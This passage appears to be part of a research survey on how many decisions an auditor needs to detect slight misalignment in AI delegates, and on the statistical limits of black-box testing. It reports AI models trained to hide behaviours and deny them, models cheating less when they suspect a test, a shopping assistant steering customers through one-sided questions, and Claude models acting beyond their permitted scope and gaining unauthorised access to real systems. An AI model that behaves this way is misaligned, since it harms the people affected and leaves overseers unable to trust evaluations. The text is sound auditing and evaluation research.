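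That effect was close to the limit of what the study could detect. In the fitted model, the label's weight is −0.135 with a standard error of 0.068. The smallest weight the study could reliably detect is 3.29 × 0.068 = 0.224, which affects Claude Sonnet 4's choices as much as a price change of about 15%. If the true effect equals the estimate, a repeat of the study would find it statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting an effect worth 2% of the price, such as a $2 bonus on a $100 product, would take about 180,000 choices.

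Position had much larger effects. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, being in the top row offset roughly a doubling of an item's price. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in a preview version but the top row in the official release, so even a large sample from one version of a model may be of little use for predicting how the next will behave.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure a model's bias as an amount of money. They offer the model two matched products, add a sentence to one product's description, and raise that product's price until the model picks it only half the time. Each added sentence required 1,152 trials per model (6 product pairs × 8 price differences × 24 repeats).

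Adding the sentence "Only a few left in stock" to a product influenced GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as much as a 1.6% price cut. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with that sentence 95% of the time. It almost always picks the option it favors, even between nearly identical products, so a tiny advantage usually decides the choice. About 11 equal-price trials would distinguish a 95% rate from the 50% expected of an unbiased model.

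Measuring the advantage precisely is much harder. A neutral factual sentence was worth 2.0%, so adding any sentence may have helped about as much as the claim of scarcity. A claim that a product was a best-seller was worth 12.9% on average, but this ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs, and rewording the task could move such estimates by up to about 8 points. Buecheler and colleagues treat anything below 3% as too small to measure reliably. A $2 bonus on a $100 product would fall below that threshold, and more repeats with the same six pairs would do little to make its effect measurable.

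GPT-4o also picked whichever product came first in 56% of all trials, and in about 65% when the added sentence had little effect. When offers are equal, the purchasing assistant's bias raises the favoured supplier's share of choices only from 50% to 55%. If that supplier always came first, a 65% order effect could look like a bias three times as large as the real one. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this by putting each product first in half of the trials. However, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that most language models showed little position bias when choosing from a list of 48 songs, less than people did.

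Small studies that find no effect are easy to overinterpret. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether a shopping assistant could favour a sponsor through the question it asks the customer. For example, it might ask whether comfort or battery life matters more, even though both products have the same battery life, and never mention the feature on which the rival is better. A separate model that knew nothing about the sponsorship then recommended a product. When Li told the assistant to leave out the rival's strength, the sponsor's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. When Li only mentioned that the platform would benefit from a sale, none of the 40 recommendations changed.

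The 40 cases came from 20 situations, each used twice with the sponsor reversed, so finding zero changes puts a cautious upper limit of 14% on the true rate of change. If all 40 cases were independent, the limit would be about 7%. A delegate that strays in 1% of decisions, like the purchasing assistant, would show no change in 40 cases two-thirds of the time.

Li's stronger manipulation also shows that an audit can miss a problem by checking the wrong step. An AI judge rated all 20 of the manipulated recommendations it checked as consistent with the customer's answers, although five were clearly worse for the customer. When the judge assessed the questions themselves, it detected that they were one-sided.

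### Testing whether two sources are the same model

An auditor may have a trusted copy of a delegate and want to know whether the one in use is still the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for checking open-weight models that companies sell access to. Without telling customers, a company might store the model's weights less precisely (quantisation) to cut costs, add a hidden watermark to its text, or retrain it.

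The auditor sends the same prompts to the trusted copy and the company's service, then compares the answers token by token. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model produces. Two answers are similar if they have the same token in many of the same positions. The test calculates

distance = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the company's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

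If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large it could be by chance, the auditor can repeatedly draw two sets of answers from the trusted copy and compare them.

Gao and colleagues' test compared two sources' answers to 25 prompts, which asked models to continue Wikipedia passages in up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each source and a false-positive rate of 5%, its median power against quantised and watermarked versions was 77.4%. It was much weaker against fp16, a mild form of quantisation. It detected retraining more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, and retraining on computer code changed the Wikipedia answers enough to be detected.

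Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. If all 31 had been faithful copies, the test would have flagged between one and two on average.

These 250 answers per source give the auditor more information than 250 purchases would, because each answer contains up to 50 tokens instead of one choice between two suppliers. If the answers were only "A" or "B", the auditor could only compare how often each one appeared. With equal offers and the noise assumed earlier, the auditor would then need more than 2,000 answers from each assistant to tell one with a $2 bias from an aligned copy.

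A difference in text also doesn't imply a difference in aims. A quantised assistant might phrase its reasons differently from the original model but buy the same products. The behaviour-shift test discussed earlier is more useful for alignment because its auditor scores the behaviour that matters.

### Searching for an unknown behaviour

In all these studies, the auditor knew what to compare. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an investigator can discover a hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

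The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in some versions of the experiment, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An AI judge counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 per set.

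With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write varied opening passages for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Averaged across tools, success was highest (51%) for targets that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and lowest (22%) for targets that had learned it from example conversations and received stronger training against confession.

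These success rates are not directly comparable with the power of a test. A success can include nine wrong guesses, and the scoring does not measure how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Repeating an investigation also helps less than the average success rate suggests, because some behaviours are harder to find than others. If every behaviour had a 35.5% chance of discovery per attempt, five attempts would find 89% of them. But in one group of models, the investigator using only chat found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. At that rate, five attempts would find it only 28% of the time.

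Some investigators misread good evidence. One target model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Investigators read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for an attempt to please the user. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

An auditor can use an open search to produce suspicions and then test each one on new decisions. Under the earlier assumptions, testing the purchasing assistant for ten suspected biases would take about 8,900 ordinary noisy decisions, compared with 5,400 for one. Needing more decisions is a smaller problem than the risk that the list omits the actual bias. That risk is probably higher for slight biases than for the behaviours in *AuditBench*, many of which the researchers deliberately made strong.

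### Repeated answers to one prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt thousands of times, but these answers are not independent decisions because they all share the prompt's particular features, such as its wording, the products it lists and their order. Repeating the prompt reduces the noise from the model's random sampling but does not change the effect of those features.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If an audit has n answers, with m answers to each prompt, then

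effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

Here ρ (rho) measures how much more alike two answers to the same prompt are than two answers to different prompts. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if all answers to the same prompt are identical.

Suppose the auditor offers the purchasing assistant the same product at the same price from both suppliers, the test that earlier required 1,080 decisions. Suppose also that each menu's product and wording shift the chance of picking the favoured supplier, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that these shifts average to zero across menus. The variance between menus is then 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance of a 50/50 choice is 0.25, so ρ is 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04.

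An auditor who asks about each of 54 menus 20 times gets 1,080 answers, but the effective number is only 1,080 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.04), or about 614. An auditor who ignores this will reject about 11% of aligned assistants instead of 5%. Restoring the planned error rates requires more menus, more answers or both.

| Answers per menu | Different menus needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
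| 5 | about 250 | about 1,250 |
| 20 | about 95 | about 1,900 |
| 100 | about 54 | about 5,400 |

A menu never counts for more than 1/ρ, or 25, independent decisions, however many times the auditor repeats it. The audit therefore needs at least 44 different menus, even with unlimited answers to each.

The loss can be larger in practice. *AMEL* (2026), which studies whether earlier messages in a conversation change a model's judgments, has 8,387 scores from 63 items. Its ρ is only 0.066, but each item has about 133 scores, so the effective number of scores falls to about 870.

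One remedy is to average the answers to each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, attributes this advice to a 2024 paper by Miller. Another remedy is to resample whole prompts with all their answers, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does.

Both methods become unreliable when there are few prompts. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and says that, with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate may have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Buecheler and colleagues had only six pairs of products for each comparison and warn that their intervals may be too narrow. The sign-flip test in *Et Tu, Brute?* is less vulnerable because it does not rely on a large-sample estimate of the standard error.

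### What the error bars should cover

Whether repeated answers count as separate evidence depends on the auditor's question. Gao and colleagues could treat ten answers to one prompt as ten observations because they were asking whether two sources differed on their 25 prompts. An auditor who wants to predict how a delegate will handle next year's purchases has to treat the prompts as a sample too.

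Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. NIST notes that evaluators often report an average score without making clear which they mean. Keller and colleagues recommend statistical models that estimate how much of the variation comes from the difficulty of each question. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which covers audits of the brands that language models recommend, advises evaluators to combine such statistical models with simulated power calculations, because the usual formulas assume independent answers.

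NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a separate set of draft practices until March 31, 2026. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that the draft asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid applying results too broadly.

A confidence interval can still be for the wrong quantity. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts led to a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody can calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

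Auditors can also report the smallest effect they could have detected, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does for an experiment on AI code editing. The researchers had planned the experiment as if repeated attempts at the same 36 tasks were independent. When they analysed it by task, the smallest effect they could detect with 80% power in one comparison was 34.9 percentage points. They had observed an effect of 27.6 points, which they could neither confirm nor rule out. They note that more tasks would have increased the power, but more attempts at the same tasks would not.

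## Divergence confined to rare or untested situations

A long, varied record can still contain few of the decisions on which the delegate and the principal differ. It may contain none if the delegate behaves differently during tests.

### One purchase in 1,000

Suppose the purchasing assistant favours its supplier only on emergency orders, which must arrive the same day and make up one purchase in 1,000. The bias on those orders is 0.02, as before. The auditor again accepts a 5% false-positive rate and wants 95% power.

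With exact choices, the assistant goes wrong on 1% of emergency orders, which is one purchase in 100,000. The number of observed decisions needed, about 3/d, therefore rises from 299 to about 300,000. An office that makes 100 purchases a day would take more than eight years to make that many.

When choices are noisy, the number of decisions needed depends on what the auditor knows. An auditor who suspects that the delegate diverges on emergency orders can apply the signed-sum test to those orders alone. The test requires 5,400 emergency orders, and the office makes 5.4 million purchases in total in the time it takes to place that many.

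An auditor who can't tell which purchases matter has to apply the test to all of them. The bias shifts the average score by 0.01 on emergency orders but only 0.00001 across all purchases, while the noise in each score stays the same. Detecting a shift 1,000 times smaller takes 1,000² times as many decisions, for a total of 5.4 billion. One factor of 1,000 comes from the rarity of emergency orders, and the other from the noise that the remaining purchases add.

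That figure applies only if the record doesn't show which orders were emergencies. For example, the assistant might learn from an email that an order is urgent, while the log contains only products and prices. If the log also records the delivery time, the auditor can include emergency orders in a list of suspected contexts. With 1,000 suspected contexts, each covering one purchase in 1,000, the auditor needs about 15 million purchases. A million such contexts would require only about 24 million purchases.

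| What the auditor can do | Decisions needed, exact choices | Decisions needed, noisy choices |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a known context to occur | 300,000 | 5.4 million |
| Wait, with 1,000 suspected contexts | 300,000 | 15 million |
| Wait, with no record of the context | 300,000 | 5.4 billion |
| Write menus for a known context | 1 | 1,080 |
| Write menus for 1,000 suspected contexts | 950 | 3.1 million |

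The principal's total loss over the audit is still $3 with exact choices and $54 with noisy choices in a known context. If the record doesn't identify the context, the loss reaches $54,000 before the auditor has enough data.

### The same dilution in contaminated benchmarks

A developer may have trained a language model on a fraction α of the questions in a public benchmark, which would inflate the model's score. An auditor checking whether α is above zero faces the same problem as the office, because the questions the model has seen are mixed with others that provide no evidence of this training.

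Shihab and colleagues, whose measure of a score's efficacy appeared earlier, proved how the count grows as α shrinks. Let c measure how differently the model responds to questions it has seen. For error rates of 5%, the best test needs about

n = [3.29 ÷ (α × c)]²

questions, so halving the contaminated fraction quadruples the count. For the emergency orders, α is 0.001 and c is about 0.0447, which gives 5.4 billion again.

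They also proved a limit on every possible test. With a false-positive rate of 5%, power can be at most

5% + ½ × √[(1 + α²c²)ⁿ − 1].

After a million noisy purchases with no record of the context, no test could catch the biased assistant more than 7.2% of the time.

The formula for n assumes that c is finite. If seen questions sometimes produce answers that the model would never otherwise give, c is infinite and one such answer is enough to detect exposure. The number of questions needed then grows as 1/α, as it does for exact choices. At the other extreme, exposure may leave no trace, and no number of questions will help. Shihab and colleagues found a case close to this extreme when they trained a small open model, Pythia-160m, on benchmark material. On their standardised scale, training on exact questions and answers shifted the model's scores by 1.01, paraphrases by 0.70 and shuffled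 wording by 0.44. Training on the answers alone shifted the scores by −0.01, which the researchers could not distinguish from no exposure.

Proving how much of a benchmark is contaminated takes more data than detecting that some of it is. Shihab and colleagues devised a lower limit on the contaminated fraction, α, that holds for any distribution of scores, but with 512 questions the limit never rose above zero. They estimate that certifying that fraction at 10% to 20% would take groups of roughly 3,500 to 79,000 questions.

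### Limits on black-box tests

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers an auditor who sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The model has a hidden switch that is on for a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in actual use. The model behaves exactly like a safe one unless the switch is on, in which case its output is always recognisably different. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car that engineers rarely test in snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

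The 1/d law also applies to an auditor who samples test inputs at random. The auditor needs about ln(1/η) ÷ ε inputs to see the behaviour at least once with probability 1 − η. If ε is 0.001, the behaviour first appears after 1,000 inputs on average, and the auditor needs 2,996 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it or 4,606 for a 99% chance. The emergency-order bias takes 100 times as many inputs to observe because the assistant chooses wrongly on only 1% of those orders, whereas Srivastava's model shows the behaviour every time the switch is on.

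Srivastava also gives a limit on how accurately the auditor can estimate the risk in actual use. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the owner always drives in snow. After 166 test drives, any method of estimating the risk has an average error of at least 21% of the extra risk from snow for at least one of two cars, the unsafe car or a safe one that looks the same in tests.

Choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. To prove this, Srivastava scatters the bad inputs so that the answer to one query never helps predict another. Each new query then has a chance ε of finding the behaviour, and m queries find it with probability at most mε. With ε at 0.001, 100 queries chosen this way succeed at most 10% of the time, compared with 9.5% for random ones.

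Behaviour scattered in this way is also rare in actual use, on average, so the expected harm is small. Srivastava needs an additional cryptographic assumption to prove that a behaviour can be common in use yet practically impossible for an auditor to find with chosen queries. Under this assumption, the conditions of use depend on a secret that the auditor lacks. An auditor who knows something about where the behaviour occurs can do much better than these limits.

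### Hidden branches

In their work on near-optimal policies, Shihab and colleagues ask how many queries it takes to identify which of M equally good policies a system follows. In their main example, the system starts at a junction that leads at random to one of M branches. Each policy takes a distinctive action on its own branch and behaves like the others elsewhere. All the policies earn the same reward, so an observer can't tell them apart by performance.

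Let b be the largest number of candidate policies that a single query can expose. After n queries, the auditor identifies the policy with probability at most

(n × b + 1) ÷ M,

so a reliable audit needs about M/b queries. In the branch example b is 1, because a query on one branch tests only one candidate. With 1,024 branches, the auditor needs 921 queries to be right 90% of the time. The assistant's 1,000 suspected contexts have the same structure, which is why an auditor who writes the menus still needs about 950 of them.

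If the system's actions are noisy, the earlier limit of M ÷ KL applies. Shihab and colleagues give an example with 1,024 possible trigger points, one of which raises the probability of an action from 50% to 52%. The limit is then about 2.6 million samples, ignoring constants. A conservative budget for a standard scan of all the points is 89 million samples.

An audit can be easy even when many policies are equally good. In an 8 × 8 grid, a robot that can move only along rows and columns has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners. Shihab and colleagues show that 14 queries are enough to identify the robot's route, because the auditor can ask for each move in turn. Half of the shortest routes begin by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates half of the candidates.

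A developer can also make the audit easier by reducing the number of policies a system might follow. Shihab and colleagues penalised departures from a trusted reference route in a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes. A small penalty left 16 acceptable routes, and a larger one left only the reference. The method depends on the reference being trustworthy.

Larger deviations also take far fewer samples to detect. In a simulated robot maze with 160 possible trigger points, detecting a shift of 0.1 in the robot's action required at least about 8,000 samples, while a shift of 0.5 required at least 320. The sample budgets for a standard scan were about 203,000 for the smaller shift and 8,100 for the larger.

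### The verification tax

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies a related problem with rare errors. Wang asks how many correctly labelled answers an auditor needs to measure the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the two match, so that it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

If a model makes errors at a rate ε, the auditor must see at least about 1/ε answers to have any chance of detecting a gap as large as ε. Measuring the gap from randomly sampled answers is harder. The smallest achievable error is roughly

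(L × ε ÷ n)^(1/3),

where L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. An auditor who chooses which confidence levels to test can reduce this to about √(ε/n).

The auditor therefore needs about L/ε² random answers or 1/ε chosen ones to measure the gap to within ε. If L and the missing constants are 1, the auditor needs about 10,000 random answers or 100 chosen ones for a model that is wrong 1% of the time. For a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time, the auditor needs about a million random answers or 1,000 chosen ones.

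Whether "better models are harder to audit", as Wang summarises this, depends on how precise the audit has to be. With 10,000 random answers, the formula gives an estimation error of 2.2 percentage points for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and 1 point for a model that is wrong 1% of the time. The estimate for the better model is more accurate in absolute terms and less accurate only relative to the model's error rate. A principal who can tolerate a fixed amount of harm doesn't need more precision as the model improves.

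Calibration is different from alignment, since a delegate can be perfectly calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal. The 1/ε threshold carries over to the purchasing assistant because an auditor must also wait for a rare divergence to occur. The 1/ε² rate for random answers comes from the calibration problem and doesn't apply directly to the assistant.

Wang showed that a self-evaluation method that never sees the correct answers can be badly wrong in the worst case, even if it uses another AI as a judge. For a delegate, the correct answers are the principal's own choices, so an auditor can't replace them with the delegate's assessment of its emergency orders, however many orders the delegate assesses.

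### How well the worst cases describe ordinary delegates

Srivastava notes that the limits come from models designed to be hard to test and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. In the hardest constructions, good behaviour on one input provides no evidence about similar inputs. Ordinary models usually generalise, so a bias on emergency orders would probably affect some other orders.

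Even a small spillover of the bias into ordinary orders can greatly reduce the number of purchases an auditor needs. Suppose a tenth of the emergency-order bias carries over to all other orders, giving them a bias of 0.002. An auditor observing noisy choices could detect this bias from about 541,000 ordinary purchases, a tenth of the 5.4 million needed to collect enough emergency orders. Ordinary purchases provide more evidence in total than emergency orders whenever more than about 3% of the bias carries over.

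Some serious failures are also common enough to appear in small samples. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. At that rate, 13 runs would have a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. But AISI ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so a long record of ordinary office work might never have shown the behaviour.

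Other failures are extremely rare in the available records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including logs from tests and training. The search confirmed four known incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found no others as severe. A random sample would have needed about 250 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four.

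All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, so an investigator who knew this could have searched far fewer transcripts. This fits the office example, where knowing the context saves more data than any improvement in the test. Without that knowledge, an auditor may miss even strong behaviours, as the investigators in *AuditBench* often did.

### When test decisions differ from real ones

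In the cases so far, the test decisions have had at least a small chance of including one where the delegate diverges. If a delegate behaves differently during tests, that chance may be zero.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example that requires no deception. A robot must cross a bridge over lava, and all 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails. A robot that has learned to follow the guardrails passes every test. An auditor who treated the layouts as a random sample would conclude, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails less than 0.3% of the time. In actual use, half the layouts have no guardrails, and the robot fails on those.

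Santos-Grueiro calls the general problem normative indistinguishability and proves a theorem about it from three assumptions:

- The auditor sees behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
- The delegate's behaviour can depend on clues about whether it is in a test.
- Two possible delegates, with different aims, behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

If a misaligned delegate and an aligned one produce the same distribution of answers in the tested situations, no amount of data from those situations can tell them apart. For example, if the purchasing assistant has a bias of 0.02 at work but none in tests, an auditor with a 5% false-positive rate will reject it 5% of the time, whether the auditor sees 5,400 test decisions or 5 billion.

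The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so the theorem matters only where that assumption is plausible. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and says that tests can still find failures in the situations they cover.

A second result limits how much behaviour can change between tests and actual use. Let I be the information, measured with natural logarithms, that the delegate's observations provide about which of the two it is in. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any set of actions can differ between them by at most

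√(2 × I).

If the delegate has no clues about whether a decision is a test, I is zero and it must behave the same way in tests and in real decisions. If its clues let it guess correctly 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and its behaviour can differ by up to 20 percentage points. Much weaker clues are enough to hide slight misalignment. A delegate that could guess correctly just 50.5% of the time could disagree with the principal in 1% of real decisions and none of the test decisions. Making tests more realistic can therefore rule out large differences long before small ones.

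### How often models consider that they are being tested

Recent models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If the purchasing assistant behaved as if unbiased in 96% of test decisions, the bias would appear in only the other 4%. Dilution would then raise the number of decisions needed from 5,400 to 5,400 ÷ 0.04², or about 3.4 million. If the auditor could identify the 4% in which the bias appears, the total needed would be 5,400 ÷ 0.04, or 135,000. But a model can consider that it is in a test without changing what it does, so the 96% figure alone isn't enough to determine how much evidence is lost in testing.

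In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic had reported that readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

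In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice attempts such a measurement by giving models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The research, which the post describes as very tentative, tested one added line in an artificial setting.

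An auditor who ran only the labelled version would have a 95% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat at least once in 42 runs. But more labelled runs would only make the 7% estimate more precise, even though the rate without the label was 34%. Comparing the two versions is a better use of runs. Detecting a difference as large as Fable 5.2's would take about 46 runs of each version, and detecting one as small as Fable 5.1's would take about 3,300 of each.

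A failure in a test is still informative when the model thinks the test is artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. A pass is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

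### Sampling real decisions

An auditor can avoid the gap between tests and real work by drawing decisions at random from the delegate's actual record. The sample is representative if nothing about a decision indicates beforehand whether the auditor will review it. But the sample covers only work the delegate has already done, so it may not predict behaviour in new situations.

Sampling can greatly reduce the number of decisions the auditor has to review, but not the number that must occur. If the log identifies emergency orders, an auditor with exact choices can review 299 of them and ignore the other 300,000 or so purchases. Combining records from many offices shortens the wait for enough emergency orders to occur. If 10,000 offices use the same assistant, each needs to contribute only 30 purchases with exact choices or 540 with noisy ones.

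When an auditor can't tell from the log which decisions are relevant, they can start with a filter that takes little compute. In its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. A filter can miss relevant transcripts, however. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth.

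The second step also depends on recognising a bad decision. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Weighting by stakes

Auditors can also sample expensive decisions more often. Suppose an emergency order costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one. If the auditor selects purchases in proportion to their price, emergency orders rise from 0.1% of the sample to about 9%. Even without a record of which orders were emergencies, the auditor would then need to review about 650,000 noisy decisions instead of 5.4 billion. The office would still have to make about 59 million purchases to supply enough emergency orders for that sample.

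As with any weighting by stakes, a bias confined to cheap orders would become harder to find.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity may show a bias more clearly than its choices do. Suppose the auditor has a probe, a small program that reads this activity and flags the bias on 90% of the emergency orders, but also raises a false alarm on 1% of other purchases. It would flag 1% of an unbiased assistant's purchases and about 1.09% of the biased one's. Detecting that difference takes about 141,000 purchases, compared with 5.4 billion when the auditor sees only the noisy choices. A probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would need only about 19,000.

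These figures assume that the auditor knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the true rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, an unbiased assistant would look slightly worse than the biased one. Srivastava gives a formula for estimating the overall risk in use with an imperfect probe, but its correction for the probe's mistakes fails when the hidden state is rare. The formula also requires samples from actual use, so an auditor with a probe must still observe the delegate at work.

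Wang proves that access to a model's weights and training data doesn't improve the basic rate for measuring calibration unless it narrows the possibilities to a family with few parameters. The purchasing probe helps because it relies on the specific assumption that the bias produces a recognisable internal pattern. An auditor would usually need examples of the pattern to build such a probe, and these are hard to collect when the bias appears in one of every 1,000 purchases and nobody knows which.

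## When the principal's choices are an unreliable standard

Most of the sample sizes so far depend on the auditor's standard being correct, whether it comes from the principal's past choices or from a rule inferred from them. If the standard is wrong, a longer record only makes the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

### How often people repeat their own choices

People often choose differently when they see the same options again. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, analysed the answers of 155 people who saw 47 pairs of gambles four times each. Two answers to the same pair matched 80.7% of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people answered 72 pairs twelve times over three days, and the match rate was 76.0%. Earlier studies with similar gambles had found rates of 89.8% and 79%.

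Suppose a person has a usual choice for every pair and departs from it with the same probability e each time. Two answers to the same pair then match with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so e is about 11% in one experiment and 14% in the other. A delegate that always made the person's usual choice would be perfectly aligned, yet it would disagree with 11% to 14% of the recorded answers.

Random variation like this means an audit requires more decisions, but it doesn't skew the result. In the purchasing example, the principal's repeated answers differed 10% of the time. If the principal and the assistant were both as inconsistent as the people in the first experiment, detecting a bias of 0.02 would take about 10,700 ordinary decisions instead of 5,400.

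Some reversals may reflect indifference rather than mistakes. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people 15 menus of lotteries five times each and let them put off a choice at a small cost. About a quarter made all 75 decisions as if maximising a stable utility function, and about half of that group were indifferent between at least two lotteries. But an auditor can't treat every reversal as a tie, because that would probably make indifference "all-pervasive", as Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959.

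Discarding the menus on which the principal wavers would also be a mistake, because a small bias affects choices mainly when the options are nearly equal. But if the principal really is indifferent, a delegate that always breaks the tie in favour of one supplier leaves the principal no worse off.

### Mistakes that repetition does not remove

Suppose the favoured supplier takes $2 off every order at checkout, but the office's old order form never showed the discount, so the principal undervalued that supplier by $2 in every past purchase. An aligned assistant that knows about the discount will look exactly like one with a bias of 0.02. An auditor who relies on the old purchases will reject the aligned assistant 95% of the time after 5,400 noisy decisions and almost always after 21,600. An assistant that had learned to copy the principal's mistake would usually pass.

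The gap the auditor measures combines the delegate's bias with the principal's error. If the principal's past choices could be off by up to $3 in either direction, a measured gap of $2 could come from a true bias anywhere from −$1 to $5. The auditor can't blame the delegate for any gap smaller than $3, however long the record is. With exact choices, an aligned assistant could therefore disagree with the standard in up to 1.5% of decisions.

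Asking the principal the same questions again doesn't lower this floor. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people became more consistent over the four rounds, but their score for choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff fell by about 1.7 points a round on a 100-point scale. Their score for choosing the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome rose by 2.2 points a round. We can't tell from their choices alone whether they were discovering a real taste for safety or settling on a rule that took less effort.

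A better remedy is to ask the principal to reconsider the menus on which the two records differ. The auditor can present all the relevant facts, including the discount, without revealing which option the delegate chose. With exact choices and a bias of 0.02, a record of 299 decisions contains about three disagreements, so the review takes little of the principal's time.

### Choices or instructions

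An auditor could instead use the principal's written instructions as the standard. The experiment by Ellis and Huang provides evidence on how well such instructions work. Each participant chose a lottery from each of 13 pairs and then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Participants had a reason to write clearly because their bonuses could depend on the agents' decisions. The participants did not know that the researchers would score the agents on their later choices.

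Agents that saw a person's earlier choices matched 74% of that person's new choices. Agents that saw only the instructions matched 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%. Two earlier choices worked as well as the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from expected utility. Two choices from easy pairs raised the match rate only to 68%.

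The problem was mostly in the instructions people wrote. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent following those instructions matched 73% of the participant's new choices. Some of the remaining mismatches probably came from the participants' own inconsistency.

The choice-based and instruction-based agents made different predictions on 25% of the questions. An auditor who used the instructions as the standard could therefore mark a quarter of the choice-based agent's decisions as wrong, even though that agent was more accurate on average.

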